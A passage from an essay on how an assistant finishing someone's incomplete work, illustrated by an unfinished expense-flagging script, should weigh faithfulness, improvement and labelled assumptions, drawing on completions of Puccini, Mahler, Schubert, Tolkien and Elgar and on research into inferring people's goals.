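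The publisher Ricordi gave the job to the composer Franco Alfano, who wrote freely where the sketches ran out. Arturo Toscanini, who was to conduct the premiere, thought too much of the ending was Alfano's own and insisted on something closer to Puccini. Alfano cut about a hundred bars and some of the words for which Puccini had left no music. At the premiere in April 1926, Toscanini stopped the performance after Liù's death, and audiences first heard Alfano's ending on the second night.

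Most opera houses still use the shortened version. Performers revived the longer one in the 1980s, and some critics prefer it because it makes Turandot's change of heart less abrupt. If they are right, Toscanini's demand for fidelity to the sketches damaged the scene that had given Puccini the most trouble.

Luciano Berio's ending, first performed in 2002, also uses many of the sketches. He linked them with music in his own, much later style, and alluded to Wagner's opera in response to the note about Tristan. He wrote a long orchestral passage for Turandot's transformation and ended the opera quietly, which gives Liù's death more weight than Alfano's loud finale does. However, the libretto Puccini had been setting ends in public rejoicing, and there is no good evidence that he had abandoned that ending. Preferring Berio's version in the theatre is a reason to perform it, but not much evidence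 of what Puccini wanted.

### Aiming at an ideal version

Developers can build an assistant that looks for improvements from the start. In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, Lam, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe asking a language model about the introduction to their own paper and getting bland advice to split up long sentences and replace technical phrases. They blame this partly on training, which makes a model satisfy many general objectives at once. They propose that the model instead guess what the person is trying to do at that moment and pursue that one goal.

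Their system, Poppins, is a browser extension. When the user clicks a button, it captures the visible screen and the text of the page and sends them to a model, whose instructions lead it through these steps:

1. Work out which application is on the screen and whether the person is writing, reading or giving feedback.
2. Identify the genre and the stage of completion, and list the goals people commonly have at that stage.
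3. Infer the intended audience.
4. Imagine an ideal version of the content and identify what is missing from the current one.
5. Simulate how the person would react to different kinds of help, and revise the list of goals.

Each goal gets a name, a short description and a weight from 1 to 10. Poppins adds the goal with the highest weight to the instructions for the next step, where a model proposes several forms of help. Another model then scores each proposal from 0 to 1 by how well it serves the goal. The user gets either advice from simulated experts or a small working program made for the task. For someone writing a science fiction story, Poppins inferred the goal "optimize narrative structure and pacing" and built a tool that tracked the characters' emotions. The writer discovered that one character came across as proud of her work, which they hadn't intended.

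Given the expense script, such a system might infer that the author wants a report a manager can act on. An ideal report would probably explain why it flagged each expense, so the system would treat that explanation as missing, although nothing in the fragment mentions it.

Lam and colleagues tested the system on screenshots of people's own tasks. Participants rated the inferred goals and compared the resulting help with help from the same model when it was given the same screenshot but no inferred goal.

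| Measure | 14 participants | 205 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the inferred goal (−3 to +3) | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Usefulness of the inferred goal (−3 to +3) | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Preferred its choice of expertise | 86% | 71% |
| Preferred its tool design | 73% | 66% |
| Preferred its feedback | 71% | 66% |

In a third test, 17 people used Poppins for an hour on their own writing. They rated the overall quality of the expert advice at 2.0, compared with 1.41 for an ordinary chat tool. The differences in usefulness, relevance and control were not statistically significant. The custom-made programs did less well, and participants found them useful no more often than the chat tool.

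These are good results for a system that saw a single screenshot and used models from 2024 and 2025. But the participants judged advice and tools, and Poppins didn't finish anyone's work. In the larger study, participants also chose which of three inferred goals mattered most, or wrote their own. Only about 2% wrote their own, though that takes more effort than picking from a list. They chose the goal the system had ranked first only 43% of the time. So an assistant can describe somebody's goals accurately and still get the priorities wrong, which matters more when it rewrites their work than when it offers advice.

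The design also has a weakness. The inferred goal steers the proposals and then serves as the standard for scoring them, so the scoring can't reveal that the goal was wrong, and the user has to notice. Lam and colleagues saw that participants quickly confirmed a goal unless it was clearly off course. Some said aloud that they wanted to change a tool, or hovered over the controls, but then left it alone. The researchers worry that people could drift towards the kinds of goals a model can easily help with.

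### How improvement moves the work away from its author

When the fragment gives little guidance, an assistant's idea of the ideal version comes mostly from the model's general sense of what good writing or good code looks like. An author who accepts enough improvements based on that sense may get a better work that no longer resembles anything they would have made.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues studied this with 60 participants from India and 58 from the United States. Everyone wrote short pieces in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, plus a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly gave some of them suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which they could accept with the tab key. Participants accepted only about 12% of the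 suggestions they saw, but the suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

In a preliminary check, the model offered Western suggestions by default but switched to Indian ones when the preceding text supplied an Indian context. An author who has written ten pages therefore has some protection from the assistant's defaults, because it has more of their material to follow. A fragment like the expense script, with one three-word comment about its purpose, leaves far more to those defaults.

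Suggestions can affect opinions too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Its slant affected the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 other people, and also shifted the writers' own answers in a later survey. The researchers chose the slant deliberately and used a language model that is now very old, so the experiment doesn't tell us how far current assistants sway people by accident. Still, an author's approval may be a weak defense of an improvement, because the assistant's text may have changed the author's mind.

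People also feel less ownership of what they write with AI help. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email alone, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI writing coach. On a seven-point scale, participants felt 1.03 points less ownership of the proposal than of the email, and 0.85 points less of the cover letter. They found writing with AI easier, by about 0.9 points. The texts they wrote with AI were no better than the emails, and raters scored the proposals slightly lower.

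Each kind of help went with a different kind of document, so some of the drop may be due to the documents. People may feel less ownership of a cover letter than of an email. The test of personalisation is cleaner because the researchers assigned it at random. For half the participants, the system extracted five features of style from a sample of their earlier writing and asked the model to match them. This raised ownership by 0.43 points and had almost no effect on quality. Participants also kept about five percentage points more of the suggested text. They felt more ownership even though more of the text came from the assistant, which suggests that at least some of the loss came from the generic voice.

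The study is a poor test of how much a skilled finisher can improve a work, because Zhang and colleagues limited GPT-4o to one short sentence at a time. But it shows that an author can lose some sense of ownership without getting a better text.

Authors might be able to undo some of the change by editing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to write pieces in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote two of the pieces alone. For four others, they supplied the details and edited a model's draft. The researchers compared the texts using software designed to recognise an author's style, which can detect similarities that a count of edited words would miss.

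Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's style. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others switched to British spelling or added religious language. But the edited texts remained closer to the model's style than to the writers' own, and different people's edited texts resembled each other more than their unassisted texts did. On average, the participants still thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone, and 58 of the 81 said they would choose to work this way in future.

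It's unclear whose judgment should count. The software may respond to features that the writers don't care about, and it compared texts written for different occasions. If the work belongs to the author, their satisfaction surely matters more than a similarity score. Their friends might still notice something odd about the wedding vows, but the study didn't test whether they would.

Someone who favours improving the work can accept all of these findings and reply that the assistants were aiming at the wrong ideal. Poppins was an attempt to replace a generic goal with the user's own, and the personalised suggestions did the same for style. This reply is reasonable, but it means an assistant that improves the work needs to know the author at least as well as one that finishes it faithfully.

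### Deciding what someone "really" wants

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec addresses both sides of this conflict. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model that follows instructions only literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails where its abilities are most needed, in cases its users didn't fully anticipate. The rent is such a case. The passage then warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own and risks paternalism. An assistant would be doing this if it quietly added separate limits, assuming the author would thank it later. OpenAI argues that going beyond specific instructions matters more as models take more consequential actions, but paternalism also does more harm in those cases.

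OpenAI's solution is that the model may raise a consideration but must leave the decision with the person. To judge what to raise, the model should think about how the person might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email.

This works well for the rent. The assistant can write `flag_large` with one limit and mention that the rent will exceed it every month. The author can understand the problem at once and may know something the assistant doesn't, for example that the rent goes through a different account.

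Raising improvements with the author works less well when there are many of them. The assistant could also ask about refunds, duplicate entries, foreign currencies and expenses exactly at the limit. If it raises everything, the author will stop reading. If it raises only what matters, it has to decide on its own what would matter to this author. The passage's only guidance is that the model can raise such considerations "when appropriate". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the document have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of these examples, since few people would object to a gentle word of caution.

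Some improvements are also hard to suggest without making them. A novelist learns very little from being told that "the dialogue could be livelier" until somebody writes the livelier dialogue. After reading it, the novelist is in the same position as Baumler and colleagues' participants, who found it hard to tell how much of a polished draft was still in their own style.

Even a simple suggestion can push people towards a particular answer. People who used Poppins tended to accept the goals it proposed, so an author who technically makes the decision may just be agreeing with the assistant. Constantin reports a useful rule from the new Model Spec, which tells the model to approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. Asking "Shall I add the separate limits that a proper expense checker needs?" practically makes the decision for the author. It would be fairer to point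 out the problem with the rent and set out the options neutrally.

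## The case for adding little and showing what was added

Whether finishers continue faithfully or try to improve the work, they have to invent something when there is no more evidence about the author. In the expense script, this happens with an expense exactly at the limit. Whatever the finisher writes there is their own choice, however well it imitates the author. On a third view, the honest course is to make only the necessary choices and show the reader which they are.

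Even a finisher who usually guesses right will get a few choices wrong. If the finisher lists the choices it made, the author can find the mistakes in minutes instead of rereading everything. When rereading, the author may also overlook a decision they never made if the imitation is good.

People who restore old buildings have a similar rule. Article 9 of the Venice Charter, a statement of conservation principles reprinted in Architektur und Denkmalpflege's *Charte de Venise 1964* (1964), requires that restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins". Any indispensable work beyond that point must look modern. Article 12 requires replacements for missing parts to suit the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that they don't falsify the evidence.

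Part of the reasoning from building restoration applies poorly to unfinished work, because a mason who replaces worn stonework may destroy evidence, whereas a finisher can work on a copy. But people can credit the author with the finisher's work just as easily when the original is preserved.

### Mahler's Tenth Symphony

Gustav Mahler drafted his Tenth Symphony in the summer of 1910 and died the following May, before he could revise and orchestrate it. The musicologist Deryck Cooke began working on the draft in 1959 for a BBC talk marking the centenary of Mahler's birth. In the booklet for Chandos' recording of the result, *Symphony No. 10*, the composer David Matthews, who later helped Cooke, describes what Mahler left and what Cooke added. A "short score" is a condensed version on a few staves, with few instruments marked.

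| Movement | Mahler's draft | Cooke's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full score, playable more or less as it stands | Tidied it up |
| 2 | Full score sketch, often very sparse in the later part | Added counterpoint based on Mahler's themes |
| 3 | 28 bars in full score, then short score, with "da capo" for the repeat | Orchestrated the rest and repeated the opening literally |
| 4 and 5 | Short score with a few hints of instruments | Orchestrated both movements |

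The draft is thin in places, sometimes a single line, but it runs from beginning to end, so Cooke didn't have to invent whole passages. His first version, broadcast in December 1960, omitted parts of the second and fourth movements. He filled these in for a full performance in 1964, then spent years revising the orchestration with Matthews and his brother Colin.

Cooke called the result "a performing version of the draft for the Tenth Symphony" and insisted that it wasn't a completion, because only Mahler could have completed the work. The distinction matters in the second movement. Matthews finds its shape not entirely convincing and thinks Mahler would probably have revised it, perhaps drastically, as he had with the scherzo of the Ninth. To write what Mahler would have written, Cooke would have had to guess at that revision. He kept the shape Mahler left instead, and claimed no more than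 that in his title.

It was harder to say how much orchestration was necessary. The last two movements of the 1964 version didn't sound entirely like Mahler, so the three men enlarged the orchestra to the size the manuscript implied. They also kept the tuba silent in the fourth movement until its coda. Here they were making an informed guess about Mahler's taste, based on a tuba part he had crossed out in a similar movement of *Das Lied von der Erde*. Joe Wheeler, in his own version, added notes only where the music was unplayable without them, while Clinton Carpenter, who did call his version a completion, worked in quotations from every Mahler symphony.

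Matthews admits that the better they did this job, the more likely audiences were to forget they were hearing a draft. The published score, Mahler and Cooke's *A performing version of the draft for the Tenth symphony* (1989), has a long introduction to the manuscript and thirty pages of notes in English and German, but concert audiences don't see them.

Some people thought even this was too much. Mahler's widow, Alma, influenced by the conductor Bruno Walter, banned further performances of Cooke's version. She withdrew the ban in May 1963, after seeing his revised score and hearing the recording, according to the Mahler Foundation's *History Symphony No. 10*. Leonard Bernstein, Georg Solti, Pierre Boulez and Bernard Haitink still felt unable to perform anything beyond the first movement, as *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* (2014) records, so Matthews overstates the case when he writes that hearing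 the whole symphony effectively silenced the purists. Erwin Ratz, chief editor of Mahler's complete works, published a performing edition of the first movement alone and tried to prevent performances of the rest.

Leaving things out can also mislead people. Playing only the first movement, though it seems cautious, turns the opening of a five-movement symphony into a separate slow piece, which Mahler never planned. Toffetti (2024), in *The "Authenticity" of the Reconstruction of Missing Parts*, argues more generally that ignoring a composer's incomplete works gives a less authentic picture of the composer than listening to reconstructions.

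### Berio's *Rendering*

Schubert sketched a symphony in D major in the last weeks of his life, in 1828. Brian Newbould made a performing version in 1980, assuming that Schubert had almost finished sketching and was nearly ready to orchestrate. Luciano Berio, who later wrote the quiet ending for *Turandot*, used the same sketches for *Rendering* (1989–90). In *Rendering (author's note)*, Berio says he set out to restore the sketches, not complete them, and mocks musicologists who "pretend they are Schubert". He compares his approach to the modern restoration of frescoes, which revives the old colours but leaves the damage visible.

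Berio orchestrated what Schubert had written, mostly in Schubert's manner. He filled the gaps between the sketches with very quiet, distant music of his own that includes reminiscences of Schubert's late works. A celesta, a bell-like keyboard instrument invented long after Schubert's death, marks the start of each of these passages. Listeners can hear the joins without a score or a programme note, which is an advantage over Cooke's method.

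But the celesta isn't a reliable guide to what Schubert left. Newbould has complained that Berio sometimes interrupts Schubert in the middle of a phrase, where the sketch has no gap. A listener will recognize those passages as Berio's but wrongly conclude that Schubert left a gap there. Berio also had to write many of the inner and bass parts, which the celesta doesn't mark. He orchestrated a counterpoint exercise he found among the sketches and worked it into the slow movement. Schubert wrote the notes of the exercise, but finding it on the same paper is weak evidence that he wanted it in the symphony.

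The published score deals with much of this. Byrne Bodley explains in *Late style and the paradoxical poetics of the Schubert–Berio Renderings* that Berio had Schubert's entire sketch printed in small type along the bottom of the pages, so a reader can compare it with Berio's version line by line. A finisher's label should likewise give the evidence for an addition as well as who made it.

*Rendering* is much better at showing its additions than at keeping them small. Berio disliked plainer treatments and dismissed Peter Gülke's earlier version, published as *Sinfonie-Fragmente*, as inartistic. Berio's approach is fine for a composer making his own work, but whoever wrote the expense script didn't ask the assistant for a commentary on it.

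### *The Silmarillion*

Christopher Tolkien did almost the opposite, adding fairly little and concealing where he had joined or added to the text. When his father, J. R. R. Tolkien, died in 1973 after more than fifty years of work on the legends that make up *The Silmarillion*, many parts existed in competing versions. His father had rewritten much of the beginning but had hardly touched the last chapters for about twenty years.

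In his 1983 foreword to *The Book of Lost Tales, Part I*, Christopher Tolkien writes that he could have kept *The Silmarillion* unpublished, printed its drafts with a commentary, or made a single consistent text. He worked towards the second option for a while. But in an essay that the Tolkien Estate publishes as *Christopher Tolkien, 'The Silmarillion'* (1977), he wrote that he feared it would "crush *The Silmarillion* beneath the weight of its own history". With help from Guy Gavriel Kay, he made the single text. He called this "a work of organization, not of completion", though he acknowledged developing some of the story from notes, changing many details, and altering the last chapters so that they made sense.

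*The Silmarillion* didn't explain which passages came from where, and readers guessed. The scholar Randel Helms concluded that the published book was Christopher Tolkien's invention. Christopher called this a serious misapprehension but accepted that his own words had caused it. Helms had credited the finisher with the author's work, though people usually worry that unmarked additions will be credited to the author. Another scholar, T. A. Shippey, tended to treat the book as a late work, although a very high proportion of a 1937 text survives in it.

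Between 1983 and 1996 Christopher Tolkien published the twelve volumes of *The History of Middle-earth*, which print the drafts with commentary. The regrets he expressed in 1983 about the 1977 book were limited, and at least one was that he had added too little. He thought it had been an error to publish the legends without a framework to explain what they were and how, within the imagined world, somebody had come to record them. He had assumed that they were the "books of lore" that Bilbo gives Frodo in *The Lord of the Rings*, but had been reluctant to "make definite what I only surmised", and by 1983 he thought he had been wrong to hold back.

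Someone who only wants to read the legends is surely better off with the single book than with twelve volumes of drafts. Christopher Tolkien took almost twenty years to publish both. An assistant can provide a clean text and a record of its decisions at the same time.

### Authors who said no

As he was dying in 1934, Edward Elgar told his friend W. H. Reed not to let anyone "tinker" with his Third Symphony, and added "better burn it". Kennedy (2014) quotes the conversation in *Elgar Payne Symphony No 3. Michael Kennedy reviews the CD*. Reed soon published a number of the sketches anyway. According to the Elgar Society's *Symphony No 3* (2014), his book about Elgar also included the composer's remarks on where each sketch belonged, which made a completion much easier to attempt.

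When news came out that Anthony Payne would complete the symphony, critics accused Elgar's family and the BBC, which had commissioned it, of defying Elgar's dying wishes, as Pappenheim (1997) reported in *Unfinished business*. The family had a practical reason to approve the completion. Copyright in the sketches would end in 2004, after which anyone could use them. Kennedy calls this the deciding factor, and according to The Spectator (1998), later attempts by others would certainly have been less skilful than Payne's.

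Payne called his work an "elaboration" of Elgar's sketches, and the published score, Elgar and Payne's *Symphony 3 (Full Score)*, includes his commentary and reproductions of sketches. A writer in The Independent wondered whether "elaboration" was too modest, since there would be no symphony without Payne's vision. A label that understates an addition doesn't help the reader much.

The novelist Terry Pratchett wanted a steamroller to crush his computers and whatever he was working on when he died, according to his friend Neil Gaiman, whom The Irish Times quotes in *Terry Pratchett's unpublished works destroyed by steamroller*. In August 2017, two years after Pratchett's death, his estate's manager, Rob Wilkins, took a hard drive containing at least ten unpublished works to a steam fair in Dorset. *Terry Pratchett's Hard Drive Crushed According to His Wishes* (2017) describes how a six-and-a-half-tonne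 roller drove over the drive several times before it went through a stone crusher.

A finisher should first check that the author really refused to let others finish the work. The rumours that Mahler had asked Alma to destroy his Tenth Symphony seem to come from a mistaken report.

If the author is alive and still owns the work, an explicit refusal binds the finisher until the author withdraws it. Suppose a comment above `load_expenses` reads "don't touch, I'm rewriting this". The assistant should leave the function alone, even if it could rewrite it. "Finish this" is a general request, so it is only weak evidence that the author has dropped a specific restriction. But a refusal covers only what the author refused, so the assistant can still write `flag_large`, just as Alma's ban on performances didn't stop Cooke from revising his score.

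When a program has a new owner, the old author's "don't touch" note no longer binds them, but it may warn of a danger they don't know about. The assistant should point it out before the owner decides to ignore it.

When the author is dead, the reason for the refusal matters. Elgar said that no one would understand, which is partly a prediction, and a good completion is some evidence against it. But if a novelist simply doesn't want strangers reading her rough drafts, her refusal doesn't depend on a prediction, and even a brilliant completion gives no reason to override it. The copyright argument is weaker than it looks, because "someone else will do it worse" would excuse almost anything that other people are free to do. The argument did give Elgar's family a reason to choose the finisher while they still could. If it's unclear whether a refusal still applies, the finisher should normally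 hold back and preserve the fragment, since somebody can finish it later.

### What the assistant would hand over

In the expense script, an assistant that adds little would leave the three working functions alone, write the missing one, and mark what it had to assume. In Python, a common programming language, the result might look like this:

```python
LIMIT = None  # TO DECIDE: the fragment gives no figure

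def flag_large(expenses, limit):
    # flag large expenses
    # ASSUMED: "large" means a single expense, not a monthly total
    # ASSUMED: an expense exactly at the limit is not flagged
    if limit is None:
        raise ValueError("Set LIMIT before flagging expenses")
    return [e for e in expenses if e["amount"] > limit]
```

The first line is a marked stub. The assistant has no evidence about the figure, so it leaves a labelled blank, and the function stops with an error message if somebody runs it before filling in the blank. An unmarked stub that returned an empty list whenever it had no limit would be much worse, because the author might conclude that the office had no large expenses.

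The assistant would also supply a short list of what it did and didn't do:

| Item | Status | Basis | To reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of `flag_large` | Added | The stub and its comment | Restore the stub |
| "Large" means single expenses | Assumed | The stub takes `expenses`, though `total_by_month` is unused | Compare monthly totals instead |
| An expense exactly at the limit | Assumed not large | None | Change `>` to `>=` |
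| The limit | Left open | None | Not needed |
| `load_expenses` | Unchanged | Drops rows with no amount, perhaps on purpose | Not needed |

If the author had also asked for a change to `load_expenses`, the assistant should save it separately from the new function. Version control, the software programmers use to record successive edits, then lets the author undo the change without losing the addition. Tracked changes let a novelist do much the same. In a story, though, the labels marking assumptions should probably go in a separate note, because a bracketed assumption in the middle of a love scene would spoil it.

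Only choices the author might care about need labels. Naming an expense `e` in the code doesn't need a comment, and listing thirty trivial assumptions would make the important one hard to find. It also helps to state an assumption's effect, for instance that the script won't flag a month in which forty small purchases total 900. Labels also let the author distinguish what they said from what the assistant inferred, a distinction OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec asks models to track.

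Not everyone who relies on the script will see the comments in its code. A manager who receives the list of flagged expenses won't, just as Mahler's audience hears the music without seeing the thirty pages of notes. So the list itself needs a heading such as "Single expenses over 500", once the author has chosen the figure.

### When a partly finished work is a failure

The author asked for a finished script and got one that won't run until they fill in a number. They could fairly complain that the assistant has left them some of the work they wanted it to do.

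Whether that complaint is justified depends partly on what the author needs the work for. Even the Venice Charter allows indispensable additions, and which additions are indispensable depends on how the work will be used. Scholars could study Mahler's draft in the facsimile that Alma published in 1924, but an orchestra couldn't play the whole symphony from it. Someone who says "finish this" about a program normally wants to run it. A labelled guess at what "large" means is much more useful than leaving `flag_large` empty because the word is ambiguous, since writing that function was most of the job.

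The complaint is also right when a wrong guess would do little harm and be easy to spot, as with the wording of a heading, or when the author needs the work before they can fill the gaps. Mozart's widow could not have collected the rest of the fee with a score full of gaps. A finisher can also leave gaps for a bad reason, such as leaving a function empty to avoid getting it wrong.

It fails for the limit. The author can probably supply the figure in seconds, and the assistant has no way to infer it. If the assistant made up a limit of 5,000, the script would run without errors but miss the laptop that cost 620, and the author might not notice for months. The same goes for a detective story that breaks off before the author has settled on the murderer. Whoever finishes it by picking one has to change clues throughout the book to fit that guess.

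Labels are still useful when an author wants every gap filled. The author can use a list of what the assistant filled in, and can delete the comments after reading them.

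## How much a fragment reveals about its author's goal

Whoever finishes the work still has to choose which assumptions to make, even if they label every one. In the expense script, labeling the assumed meaning of "large" shows the author what to check but doesn't improve the guess. How good the guess can be depends on how much the fragment reveals about the author's goal. There is a standard way to calculate this, and researchers have tested how well people and machines do it.

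### Bayes' rule and the expense script

The calculation has four steps:

1. List the goals the author might have.
2. Give each goal a *prior*, the probability it has before anyone looks at the fragment.
3. For each goal, estimate the *likelihood*, which is how probable this fragment would be if the author had that goal.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Each goal's share is its *posterior*.

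As a formula, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{fragment}) = \frac{P(\text{fragment} \mid \text{goal})\; P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{fragment} \mid g)\; P(g)}$$

Suppose that 60% of programmers who write "flag large expenses" mean single items and 40% mean monthly totals. The most informative part of the script is `total_by_month`, a function that nothing calls yet. An author who wants to check monthly totals needs a function like that, so we can assume a probability of 0.8 that they would write one. An author who wants to check single items has little use for it but might be planning some other report, so we can assume a probability of 0.2.

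| Meaning of "large" | Prior | Likelihood of an unused `total_by_month` | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Monthly totals | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

So one unused function makes monthly totals the better guess. The other two don't favor either goal, because the author would need to load expenses and read dates for both.

These numbers are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. With a prior of 0.8 for single items, the two readings would be equally likely. The stub's input, `expenses`, is also evidence. Suppose an author who wants single items would use that input nine times out of ten, and an author who wants monthly totals three times out of ten. Then the posterior for monthly totals drops from 0.73 to 0.47, and an assistant could reasonably assume single items.

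That last step assumes the two clues are independent given the goal, which is doubtful. Someone who has just written `total_by_month` might well pass `expenses` to the stub and call that function inside it. If so, the input's name is weaker evidence than it looks, and the posterior should stay closer to 0.73.

Leaving a possible goal off the list is a worse problem than estimating its probability poorly. If the author meant "above the department's average" and the finisher never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will give it any probability.

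### An author who makes mistakes

The likelihoods above were guesses. A more principled approach is to model how an author with a given goal would behave. We can't assume they always take the best step, because then a single slip would give their true goal a probability of zero. The usual model is a *noisily rational* author, who is more likely to take better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

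$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \propto e^{\beta\, V(\text{action},\, \text{goal})}$$

Here *V* is how much the action helps with the goal, minus the effort it takes, and β is how reliably the author picks good actions. When β is zero, the author picks actions at random, and when it is very large, the author almost always picks the best one.

Suppose that writing `total_by_month` is one unit better than skipping it for an author who wants monthly totals, and one unit worse for an author who wants single items. A β of about 1.39 gives the 0.8 and 0.2 used above. Other values give these results, with the same priors:

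| β | Likelihood if monthly totals | Likelihood if single items | Posterior for monthly totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

The same fragment therefore reveals more if its author is careful. Someone finishing a program who has seen the author's other programs can judge whether the author tends to leave useless functions in the code.

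### Inverse planning

Planning means working out what to do to reach a goal, and an observer can reverse the process to infer someone's goal from what they did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

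In some mazes the middle wall was solid, and in others it had a gap. When the dot went around a wall that had a gap, participants thought B was less likely to be its goal, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. `total_by_month` is a similar detour, because an author who only wanted to compare single expenses with a limit could have flagged them right after loading them.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with several models. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot was heading for at an earlier point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

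| Model of the dot | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one goal throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| May stop at a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| May change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Is heading wherever its last step pointed | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The crude last-step rule did surprisingly well, mostly because the models made similar predictions for most of the animations. It failed when the latest steps fitted A and B equally well but the earlier path favoured A. In those cases, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about the same probability. A tool that reads only the last few lines before the cursor would make the same mistake.

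The model that allowed for changing goals did best, which complicates the 0.73 figure. The author may have written `total_by_month` while planning to check monthly totals, then switched to single items by the time they reached the stub. The unused function would then be good evidence of a goal they no longer have. If the project's history shows that the stub is much newer than the function, a finisher should give the function less weight.

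These correlations measure how well the models match people's judgments, not how often people are right. The participants also knew there were only three possible goals, but someone reading a half-written program isn't given such a short list.

### Authors whose plans fail

Many mistakes happen because someone didn't think far enough ahead, but the noisily rational model treats mistakes as random slips. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead models an agent that can only plan so far. The agent searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit, then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found. When that plan ends or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

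In one of their examples, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. A model of a short-sighted planner can explain this mistake, because such a planner would waste the key on that door if it wanted the blue gem. Some earlier methods couldn't explain it, because they assumed that the goal is always achievable, and the agent had just made its goal impossible.

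The observer's method works with a collection of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan:

- When the agent acts, the method extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to guesses that predicted the action.
- When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones.
- It also proposes goals close to where the agent is now, so a goal it dropped earlier can return.

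Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that this outperformed earlier Bayesian methods, often with far less computation.

If the author plans perfectly, the stub's single `limit` means that they have thought about the rent and want the script to flag it every month. If they plan only a step or two ahead, as this model assumes, they probably never thought about the rent, so the single limit is little evidence that they want the flag.

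Very young children can work out what someone was trying to do from a failed attempt. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do something simple, such as pull apart a toy dumbbell. When the children got the toys, they completed the intended act about four times in five, roughly as often as children who had watched the adult succeed and much more often than children who had seen no attempt. Children seldom completed the act after watching a mechanical device make the same failed movements.

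Infants also seem to notice whether somebody had a choice. In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands, only 21% did. The researchers suggested that infants assume an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head. The study had only 27 infants, and Paulus and colleagues (2011) later proposed a simpler explanation, which is that infants need to lean on their hands to reach the lamp with their heads, and only the adult with free hands showed them a movement they could copy.

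The reasoning is sound whether or not infants use it, and it applies to `load_expenses`. If the program would crash on a row with no amount, the author may have dropped such rows just to get it running. If listing them separately would have been just as easy, dropping them looks more like what the author wanted.

### What people have already arranged

A fragment usually shows the result of the author's work but not the steps that led to it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a method for this situation. They imagine a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests she has taken care not to break it.

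The method assumes that Alice is noisily rational and has been acting for some time before the robot arrives. For each set of preferences she might have, it considers every history that could have led to the present state and adds up the probabilities:

$$P(\text{state now} \mid \text{preferences}) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in this state}} P(\text{history} \mid \text{preferences})$$

It then picks the preferences that best explain the state, after allowing for a prior, and combines them with Alice's actual instruction. Shah and colleagues tried it in five small simulated worlds:

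| World | What the robot could see | What it inferred | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | An intact vase near Alice's route | Breaking vases is bad | Walked around it |
| Toy train | An intact train moving along a track | Breaking the train is bad, but its position doesn't matter | Avoided the train and the vase |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that had been empty | Alice wants apples in the basket | Picked more, without any instruction |
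| Batteries | A running train and one battery gone | Alice wants the train running and doesn't want batteries | Put the last battery in the train |
| Distant vase | An intact vase far from Alice's route | Almost nothing about vases | Broke it |

They compared this robot with a simpler one that they penalised for changing anything. The simpler robot avoided both vases but picked no apples, and it immediately broke the toy train to stop it moving. A finisher who tries to preserve every feature of a fragment can do similar damage.

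Alice had no reason to go near the distant vase, so its survival isn't evidence that she cared about it. Similarly, if the office has never had a refund, the script's failure to handle refunds isn't evidence of what the author wants done with them. The robot did spare the distant vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider possible histories in which she could easily have broken it.

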